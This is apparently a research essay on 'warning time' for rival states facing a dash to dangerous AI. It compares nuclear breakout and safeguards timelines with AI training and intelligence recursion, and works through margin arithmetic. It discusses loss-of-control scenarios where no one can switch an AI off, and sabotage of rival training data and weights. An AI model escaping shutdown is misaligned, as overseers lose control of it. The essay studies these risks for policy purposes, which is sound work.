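# Warning time against the speed of a dash to dangerous AI

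## Why warning time matters

Warning time is the time between when other states first notice a rival's dangerous AI project and when it is too late to stop it. Military planners have long considered warning time for invasions and missile attacks. In AI, it comes up chiefly because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that the great powers can keep one another from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to one. This threat can deter a state only if its rivals could find the project, work out what it is, decide to act and carry out the sabotage before the project succeeds.

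### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. To make one, a developer starts with chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. The developer installs tens of thousands of them or more in a data center, a building with a heavy supply of power and cooling, and connects them so that they work on one job. Engineers call the chips' processing "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

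The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer's software feeds the model text from the web, books and computer code, has it predict each next fragment, and shifts the weights a little in whatever direction would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that software can mark, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests, and the training software shifts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. Developers rely on this stage to turn a text predictor into a system that can work through a long job by itself.

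An AI model's capability depends heavily on compute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its scores on standard tests, and they note that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. This makes it easier to monitor a rival, because chips and power lines take up physical space and are easier to observe than ideas.

Stopping a project becomes much harder once training ends. The trained model is a file of weights, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The owner can copy the file, send the copies to other sites, and run one on a small fraction of the chips that training took. During training, an attack on the data center interrupts the work, though it may not undo it, since developers save half-trained weights at intervals and can resume if they find other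 chips. After training, copies of the finished model may survive elsewhere even if the data center is destroyed. The owner would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, so attacks would not be pointless, but the attacker would have to find every copy or hit every site with enough chips to matter.

### What a rival would fear

In these arguments, states compete for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A government might fear that a rival will get it and keep it under control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage this could bring. In the milder one, which they call "subnuclear dominance", the owner has something like a cyberweapon that can wreck a country's infrastructure in one attack, but nuclear weapons still protect the other side from conquest. In the extreme one, a "strategic monopoly", nuclear weapons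 no longer give that protection, because AI locates the submarines and mobile launchers on which a deterrent depends or makes possible a missile defense that stops whatever the enemy fires back. Nobody has built any of these things. Their more general point, which does not depend on a particular weapon, is that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them.

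A government might also fear that its rival will build superintelligence and fail to control it. This could happen through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous research. In their example, an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times, which in theory provides the labor of a million researchers who never sleep. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and people could hardly check each new system before it began designing the next. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs such a process at full speed. Their judgment does not rest on a calculation, but a rival government could be alarmed without being certain of it. Promises of peaceful intent would not help much, because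 the danger does not depend on the owner's intentions, and even the owner's allies would have reason to object.

A state would start such a project because it fears that someone else will. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They suggest that officials who believe they are in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" to explain why neither Washington nor Beijing sees a reason to slow down.

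Here, a *destabilizing AI project* is one that rivals believe could give its owner overwhelming power or escape its owner's control. The definition depends on rivals' beliefs because those beliefs would move them to act. Some evidence suggests that security services already think about foreign models in this way. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities and a risk to Chinese infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. His warning was also far from a threat of sabotage, and it concerned models he could name in a magazine article, which he could not do with a secret project.

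### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on nuclear-era mutual assured destruction (MAD). They offer it partly as advice and partly as a description of the current situation. Great powers can spy on one another's AI companies and damage one another's data centers, so a government that tries to gain dominance should expect its rivals to cripple the attempt.

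Under MAIM, states have to watch the work going on inside their rivals' AI developers. The authors think this is fairly easy. They write that at most companies, an unpatched flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough for a spy. They would also like inspections, because some large data centers merely serve customers and nobody gains from attacking those. Perhaps AI systems could do the inspecting, examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility is making a dangerous new model. The authors single out the intelligence recursion as the activity worth deterring. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, defend it as a usable *red line*, an activity to which a state has said or hinted that it will respond. They concede that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is too loose a threshold for a rival to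 know what to avoid.

The threat escalates in steps, starting with covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints and its engineers may blame bad luck. The next step is open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on the power plants that supply it. Missile strikes on the building are a further step, though the authors doubt that anyone would need them, and the last step is threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors say governments should explain these steps to each other beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war, and should build data centers far from cities.

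MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, and the difference that matters here is timing. Under MAD, neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would keep enough weapons, on submarines for instance, to destroy the attacker in return. Even a country taken completely by surprise could retaliate, and both sides know this in advance. MAIM has no equivalent. If a rival reaches a strategic monopoly, retaliation may no longer be possible, and if the rival loses control of its AI, retaliating against it achieves nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, in which states act when they see an imminent threat rather than wait for an attack, and compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

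The proposal therefore assumes that somebody will notice the project while it can still be stopped. MAD largely doesn't need this assumption once both sides have forces that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to think that a rival could find the building and damage it. Satellites can see a giant desert facility, they argue, and burying one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, during which saboteurs could get at it. They say less about whether the rival would know what was running inside, or since when. The article that introduced the proposal to TIME readers has the same gap. In its example, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers once Beijing has reached the "cusp" of recursively self-improving superintelligence, which assumes that Washington already knows where Beijing stands.

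How much the gap matters depends on speed, a point critics of MAIM have emphasized. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could finish in days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, "plenty of time to disrupt."

### Where the time goes

An imagined case shows why even months may not be plenty of time. On day 0, without any announcement, the government of country A orders its leading AI company to turn a large data center over to AI systems that will design their own successors with almost no human involvement. If nobody interferes, country B's last chance to stop the effort will come on day 180. Those 180 days are the *dash*.

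On day 50, an analyst in country B's intelligence service notices that the company has cut back its public chatbot while its data center draws as much power as before. The *detection lag*, the time from the start of the project to the first signal, is 50 days.

The signal may only mean that the company is training an ordinary new model or has a technical fault. Analysts argue and ask for more collection, but they make no progress for weeks, until an employee of the company talks. On day 110 the service tells its country's leaders that country A is running an intelligence recursion and that they can rely on this judgment. The 60 days between the signal and the judgment are the *assessment lag*.

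The leaders take 21 days to decide how to respond, which is the *decision lag*. The foreign minister wants to try a private warning first, an ally objects to any attack, and somebody recalls an earlier assessment that the service delivered just as confidently and later withdrew. On day 131 they settle on sabotage. The cyber unit then has to break into the controls of the data center's cooling system, which it has never entered before. On day 161 the chips overheat and the work stops, after a *response lag* of 30 days.

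Country B has succeeded. The dash was 180 days long, and 50 days passed before anyone noticed, so Country B had 130 days of warning time. It used 111 of them, and the 19 left over are its *margin*.

If the dash takes 120 days and nothing else changes, warning time falls to 70 days. The assessment, decision and response still need 111 days, so the margin is minus 41 days. The leaders receive a correct judgment on day 110 and are still discussing it when the project succeeds ten days later, even though the intelligence service did its job as well as before. If the cyber unit had broken into the cooling system years earlier, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect such units to do routinely, the response might take three days instead of 30. Country B would recover 27 days but would still be two weeks late.

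These figures are invented, and nobody has yet run an intelligence recursion that could supply real ones. But AI already does a substantial part of AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also said of AI that fully develops its own successor, "We are not there yet." In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finished an 11-week study inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR called that share uncertain, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind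 it. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. The same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

METR was confident that the speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. An outside observer who tracked only the company's chips and power, as country B's analyst might, could therefore have missed it. METR, by contrast, had access to confidential research, staff interviews and results from unreleased models.

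## Setting up the comparison: when the clock starts and stops

The 19 days that country B had left over came from a subtraction that works for any dash:

margin = dash duration − detection lag − assessment lag − decision lag − response lag

Suppose a dash takes 12 months, and a rival needs four months to detect it, one to assess it, two to decide what to do and one to respond. These lags add up to eight months, so the margin is four months. Now suppose the dash takes six months and the rival's lags stay the same. The margin is minus two months, and the sabotage takes effect two months after the project succeeds. The rival still gets two months' warning, but it needs four months to assess the project, decide and respond.

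With these lags, the rival breaks even if the dash takes eight months. Calculating this figure first helps because it is often easier to judge whether a project would take more or less than eight months than to estimate how long it would take.

The formula assumes that the four steps happen one after another. A government needs less time than the sum of the lags if it prepares its sabotage while the analysts are still arguing, and more if it sends the question back to them after an inconclusive meeting.

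The duration of a dash is hard to define because it depends on which events start and stop the clock. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same two choices for decades, and most people who think about warning time for AI borrow from them.

### The nuclear model

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas. Uranium counts as highly enriched once the share reaches 20%. Many states hold some of these materials for power or research, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, has to notice if a state takes any to make a bomb.

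The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives estimates of "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition also set timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly a bomb's worth. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The corresponding section of the 2022 edition no longer lists the goals.

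| Material the state starts with | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times start late because they assume that the state has already built the plant it needs, practiced on dummy parts, and made and tested every non-nuclear component of the bomb. They also leave out the time to move the material to the plant, and they stop before the weapon is assembled. These choices make the dash look short, which is prudent for an inspector who can't see how far the preparations have gone.

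Even so, the goals are loose. In 2001 the agency wrote that detection time should roughly match conversion time. But a state with plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, and inspectors could take a month to notice and still meet their goal. The margin would be minus 20 days, before counting the time needed to assess the finding and decide on a response. In the other rows the goal equals or exceeds the longest conversion time. Inspections on this schedule might deter a state that fears being found out, but they can't guarantee that anyone will stop it unless the steps left out of the conversion time happen to be slow.

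The other way to get a margin is to keep the state further from a bomb, and the negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried this. They worked with *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to acquire enough material for one weapon. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which set out the framework reached that April, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would lengthen it to at least a year for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium, and its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. It would also limit its research on better centrifuges, since more efficient machines would have shortened the breakout time.

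Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* traces the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore thought a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility." By January 2015 a year was the administration's official aim, on the assumption that it would leave time to detect a violation, impose sanctions and, if those failed, use force.

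Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh (2015) doubted this in *The Iran Time Bomb*. Michael Hayden had run the CIA, Olli Heinonen had been a deputy head of the IAEA, and Ray Takeyh was a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. They wrote that American intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories might need months to confirm that a signal was real. The IAEA would then have to ask Iran for access to the suspect site, and the haggling could take months more. The Security Council would need at least a few more months to agree on sanctions, which would only then begin to hurt. If each stage took three months, nine months of the year would be gone before any sanctions were agreed.

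Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, saw "little practical difference between six, 12 or 24 months of breakout time," because the United States could launch air strikes within days. Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on the planned response, and the two sides disagreed more about that than about Iran. A year is probably too short for sanctions to work, and the Wisconsin Project cites the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston's view that no new round could change the Iranian leadership's mind in that time. Six months may be more than enough for bombing, if a president is willing to order it on the evidence available.

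Bombing also has a drawback that the formula omits. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), 17 months later Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities, or into a separate enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared to the agency in 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the plants that the inspectors knew, but whatever Iran does next will be harder to see. Sabotaging an AI project could have the same result if the owner rebuilds it in secret.

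### What carries over to AI

The method also works well enough for AI. An estimator picks a start and an end, assumes the other side has already prepared, and compares the time from start to end with the lags. If the margin is too small, governments can try to restrict the inputs until the dash takes longer, and agreeing on a breakout time for AI would be one way to do this. Chips would be the equivalent of centrifuges, because few can make them and their number limits how fast the work can go.

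Counting centrifuges or chips can understate a program's capacity because the count leaves out how efficient they are. Heinonen and Henderson, in *How to Make Sure Irans One Year Nuclear Breakout Time*, warned that outsiders did not know exactly how efficient Iran's centrifuges were, so American estimates of its capacity could be too low. An AI developer that finds a better training method likewise gets more out of the same chips. The problem is bigger in AI because software can improve overnight on hardware that is already running.

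Nuclear material is also unusually easy to track. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, and that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors who track the material are therefore monitoring the most important step. Even with these advantages, the early inspection system concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite it. AI inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but the dangerous product is a file, which emits nothing, and they would also have to worry about undeclared data centers.

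The timetable for nuclear verification would also be too slow. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that the IAEA draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year. A six-month dash could begin and end between two of these conclusions. Some of the agency's tools work faster, including a database of news, journal articles and social media that refreshes twice a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. It would be more useful for picking up a first signal than for reaching a reliable judgment.

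The most important difference is that better AI speeds up AI research, while enriched uranium doesn't speed up a centrifuge. A stockpile of enriched uranium does give a state a head start, because some of the work is already done, which is why the Iran deal cut the stockpile. An inspector who knows the size of the stockpile and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges can therefore still calculate how much time is left.

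To see how feedback changes that calculation, suppose a project needs 12 steps of progress and the first takes a month. If every step takes a month, the project lasts a year, and a rival that discovers it after six steps has six months left. If each step takes 20% less time than the one before, the project lasts about 4.7 months, and a rival that discovers it after six steps has less than a month left. Research might instead get harder as the easy ideas run out, which would make later steps take longer. Either way, an observer can't assume that the second half of the work will take as long as the first, and a breakout time that was right when two governments agreed on it could be badly wrong a year later.

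AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity." People can dispute whether 25 kg is the right figure, but it is a measurable amount. Nobody can say how much AI research ability, run on how many chips, would be enough to produce a strategic monopoly. So the starting event has to be something else that an observer could recognize.

### Where to start the clock

Five events are the obvious candidates for when the clock starts or stops. The times in the table are rough judgments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long states with different starting points would need to make their own chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability.

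| Starting event | Time it leaves | How visible it is | How often innocent activity looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Probably more than a year | High for large open orders, much lower for smuggled or home-made chips | Almost always, since every cloud company buys them |
| Building a site | Many months to a few years | High, because satellites can see a large site and its power lines | Very often, since many data centers just serve customers |
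| Starting a large run | Weeks to months | Middling, because outsiders may see that the chips are busy but not what they are doing | Often, since every frontier developer trains new models |
| Reaching a tested capability | Unknown, perhaps very little | Low, unless the developer publishes the result or somebody leaks it | Often, since a model built to write software may pass the same test |
| Beginning an intelligence recursion | Days to years, depending on whom one believes | Low, because the building and chips may be the same as before | Less often, though ordinary research with heavy AI help looks similar |

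The evidence of a dangerous project mostly gets stronger further down the table, but the time to act on it gets shorter. If a government treats chip purchases as the start of a dash, it will have plenty of time but will suspect much of the technology industry. If it waits for a recursion, it will suspect far fewer projects but may learn of the real one too late. Nuclear inspectors can quantify their false alarms. The IAEA's 2001 glossary says that the statistical tests for missing material should raise a false alarm no more than about 5% of the time. No row of this table has a comparable figure.

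Visibility, which the first three rows depend on, could also get worse. Barnett and Scher think it is probably high now because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the bottom row as its main red line. David Abecassis criticizes this choice in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for the ability to halt frontier AI development. He says a rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the red line, others must be able to see the crossing, and both sides must understand where the line is. A recursion, he argues, is roughly the latest point at which anyone could react. The line permits AI systems that write software by themselves, and the step from there to something like a cyberweapon that can disable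 a nuclear arsenal might be so short that rivals would need better monitoring and a faster response than they could realistically have.

Abecassis sees three difficulties with a government moving the line back to the capability that makes a recursion possible. AI improves broadly, so a company that only wants a better programming model will probably get a better AI researcher as well, and a line against either would catch both. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. And a model can get considerably better after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work at length, so a rival may learn little about what a model can do in June from a test it failed in March. A foreign government would face these difficulties with less information than the developer has.

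His other objection concerns small steps, or "salami slicing". If a state advances only in small steps, its rivals may never be able to point to a moment when it crossed the line. AI companies already use AI in their research, and Abecassis expects the resulting speed-up to grow smoothly. Suppose AI does half of a company's research in spring, 60% in summer and 70% in autumn. A rival waiting for a switch to full automation would not see one. It could have objected at any point, but each step looked much like the one before, which it had let pass.

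This tactic is familiar from arms control. Hayden and colleagues expected that any Iranian cheating would "always be incremental and never egregious," with a series of small violations that never provoked a crisis. The IAEA distinguishes *protracted diversion*, in which a state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, from *abrupt diversion*, in which it takes that quantity all at once. To detect protracted diversion, inspectors add up how much material should be there and compare that with how much is there. This works because amounts of material can be added in kilograms, but there is no common unit for adding a somewhat better coding model to a somewhat smaller role for people in choosing experiments.

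Because progress comes in small steps, the dash has no natural first day. Anyone estimating a margin has to choose one by convention, for instance the day on which AI does 90% of the research without human help. Even then, the only reliable measurements would be those made inside the company, as METR's were at Anthropic.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still affect what people do. Governments could start with a vague threat and clarify it in continuing talks. If the talks fail, the other side would learn from a first, limited act of sabotage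 that it had gone too far.

This is a good answer to part of the objection. A rival can work right up to a precise line, but may stop sooner if it doesn't know how many slices it can safely take. Ambiguity helps less with warning time. If somebody took down the power grid, everyone would know the same day, and there would be no deadline for deciding how hard to hit back. With a recursion, the project's rival has to work out whether it is happening at all, and has to do so before the project finishes. A vague line probably makes that slower, because analysts must judge whether the activity is serious enough as well as whether it is real, and ministers who never agreed on a threshold have to agree on one during the crisis. Ambiguity may therefore deter more dashes but lengthen the assessment and decision lags in those that go ahead.

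Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a recursion might prove too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. In that case, they say, the inspections and other transparency measures they favor could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis finds this circular. A rival is supposed to accept inspections because it fears sabotage, but the threat of sabotage isn't credible until others can see whether the rival has crossed the line, which requires inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could avoid this problem by starting with the spying they already do on one another. Whether that is enough depends on how much spies can learn about a recursion, which neither side has shown.

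Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. In the table's terms, he accepts many innocent matches in exchange for time and visibility. He also accepts that the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. His line needs a general agreement to restrict chips, because a government could not realistically bomb every large data center on the grounds that a dash might one day start there.

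### Where to stop the clock

The last moment when others could still stop the project is just as debatable. It might be the day training of the dangerous model ends, because stopping a project gets much harder after that, though this date is less precise than it sounds because models improve after training. It might instead be the day the weights have been copied to other sites. Copying is quick, and a cautious owner could send out half-trained weights every day of the run, which would put this end point before the end of training. Or it might be the day the owner can use its advantage, when the AI has designed a weapon or a defense and somebody has built it, tested it and put it into service.

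The third end point gives a rival the most time but also a harder job. The rival would have to deal with the copies as well, perhaps against defenses that the new AI had helped design, so a longer dash would also mean a longer response lag. If the fear is instead that the owner will lose control of its AI, the clock stops when nobody can switch the system off any more, whether or not the owner has gained a usable advantage from it.

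Iran shows how easily people confuse one end point with another. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* calls it an over-simplification to count only the time to one bomb's worth of material. i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign*, relaying a Reuters report of May 2026, gives an American estimate of nine months to a year and calls it both Iran's breakout timeline and its window for weaponization (making a weapon), which are different things. The same article mentions about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, whose location the IAEA can't verify. It contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, the amount the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. A clock that stops when Iran has enough material therefore stopped long ago, though Iran may need most of a year to make a weapon.

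The effect of both choices shows up in a single invented AI project. A state orders chips in month 0, starts building in month 4 and starts a large training run in month 16. In month 20 the new model passes a test of its ability to do AI research, and in month 21 the state sets copies of it to work on their successors, with no people involved. Training of the dangerous successor ends in month 24. Copies reach other sites in month 25, and the state has a usable weapon in month 30. A rival has the same lags as before, four months to detect whichever event it watches for and another four to assess, decide and respond. Its margin, in months, would be:

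| Event the rival responds to | Until the model is trained | Until the weights are copied | Until the advantage is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order | 16 | 17 | 22 |
| Start of building | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Start of the large run | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Tested capability | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| Start of the recursion | −5 | −4 | 1 |

Two analysts can agree on every date and lag and still disagree about whether a red line at recursion would work. One thinks the rival must act before training ends, and concludes that it would be five months too late. The other thinks the rival has until the weapon is ready, which leaves a month to spare. That margin would disappear if hunting down copies of the AI took even two months longer than wrecking one data center.

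The large margins in the top row are unrealistic. The rival may well hear of the chip order by month 4, but it can't reach a reliable judgment a month later, because nothing yet distinguishes the order from a cloud company's. If the analysts can't be sure until month 17, a month into the large run, the assessment lag is 13 months instead of one, and the margin before training ends falls from 16 months to four.

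Using two starting events in one calculation is a worse mistake. An analyst might count the dash from the chip order, which makes it 24 months long, then subtract the eight months that the rival needs once a recursion has begun, and get a margin of 16 months. But a rival that reacts only to the recursion gets its first signal in month 25, so its detection lag is 25 months when counted from the chip order. Its true margin is minus five months, as in the bottom row. Counting from an earlier event improves a government's margin only if the government is prepared to act on earlier signals.

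## How long a training run or other sudden gain takes

For a large training run, an estimator can replace "weeks to months" with a division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved)

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, on 100,000 chips that together manage 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and does useful work at 40% of that peak. A million chips at the same efficiency would finish in about 14.5 days. In the imagined case of countries A and B, country B stopped the project on day 161, which would have been about two weeks late for the 145-day run and almost five months late for the 14.5-day run.

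A developer would struggle to keep a million chips at 40% utilization. Each chip processes its share of the data, and then they all exchange results before the next step begins, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 26 minutes, and a run on a million would have one every 2.6 minutes.

The Information reported, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, that Elon Musk's company xAI was using only about 11% of the peak performance of some 500,000 Nvidia chips. At that rate the million-chip run would take 53 days. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* attributes much of xAI's low figure to immature software. It gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, so size alone doesn't explain the problem. Building in haste can also make training less efficient.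 xAI filled Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis, with three generations of Nvidia chips as they became available, and Tom's Hardware relays an investment bank's view that the mixture made the site inefficient for training. A government that commandeered chips from several companies for a dash might have the same problem.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. On 100,000 chips, that range would lengthen the 145-day run to 165–386 days. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips a project has could still misjudge the length of its training run by a factor of two or more.

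### How long real runs last

Epoch AI, which tracks the chips, money and time that go into AI, has the best public figures on pre-training. Using 38 large language models released since 2020, it found that the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, someone from Epoch wrote that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example.

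There is an economic limit to how long a training run should last, because a developer who waits can start with better methods and chips. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that methods and chips together improve by a factor g each year. A run of L years starts L years before the deadline, with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of g^L than those available at the end. What it achieves is therefore proportional to L ÷ g^L, which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch estimates that software improves 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35 times, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027.

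This limit applies to a developer trying to get the most out of its chips. A state trying to finish before its rivals react would add chips to shorten the run. The limit also falls as progress speeds up. If AI help raised software progress to tenfold a year, the limit would drop to about 4.6 months.

Epoch also thinks that developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, with some engineering effort. If the owner of the 145-day run doubled its chips on day 50, the remaining 95 days of work would take 47 or 48 days, and training would end around day 98. A rival that had estimated the end date from the chips present on the first day would expect training to end about 47 days later than it actually would.

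The formula covers only the final run, and developers do a lot of computing before it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI had to do all that exploration from scratch on the same chips, the work would take roughly four years, including the 145-day final run. But a leading developer has done most of its exploration before any dash starts, and a follower can skip some of it by learning what worked for others. Final runs should then take up a larger share of a follower's spending, which fits MiniMax's figure but not Z.ai's. Denain and Wu say that three companies are too few to settle it.

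### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

A developer that already has a good pre-trained model can improve it with reinforcement learning alone. This takes less computing but uses the chips inefficiently, because the model has to write out answers before the software can score them. Denain and Wu assume chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in this stage, and their appendix uses a lower range of 1–10%.

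*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two small models to reason in Cantonese. In the main reinforcement-learning stage, writing answers took 81% of the time for one model and 87% for the other. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens (fragments of text), but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and the rest of the system waited for them. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the other training. Failed attempts took another 775.

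Measured runs on small models last from hours to days. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 16 to 44 hours for a model with 32 billion weights on 256 H100 chips. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports around ten days for a model of the same size on 64 H800s. The total chip-hours are not very different, so the first paper's larger number of chips probably explains much of the difference in time.

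Extra chips may help less with the long tasks that matter for a dash. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that one attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two could require more than a million tokens. A model writes tokens one after another, so at 100 a second an attempt would last almost three hours. If each round of attempts built on the last, 500 rounds would take 58 days however many chips the developer had. Developers can shorten this by starting the next round without waiting for the slowest attempts, or by training the model to be brief, as *Anti-Length Shift* did. My figures of 100 tokens a second and 500 rounds are illustrative, but a frontier run of one to four months seems plausible.

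Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the post-training techniques for reasoning introduced around September 2024 let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at coding and many other tasks. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it is based on limited data and varies by test.

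Developers have already achieved much of that gain. Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra computing while it was a tiny part of training, and in *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expected growth to slow once it was as large as the rest of training. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, reinforcement learning and related techniques now account for more than half of American companies' computing, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Another jump of the same size would probably need another new technique.

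### Building a site first

If a state lacks the chips or somewhere to put them, construction takes up most of the dash. The fastest well-documented case is Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, and estimates that the site had 100,000 chips running by September 2, 131 days later. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI’s Colossus 2*, give 122 days and say xAI built it "from scratch", although xAI had converted an old Electrolux building. A state with an empty factory and a good power supply might match that time, but one starting with a field probably couldn't.

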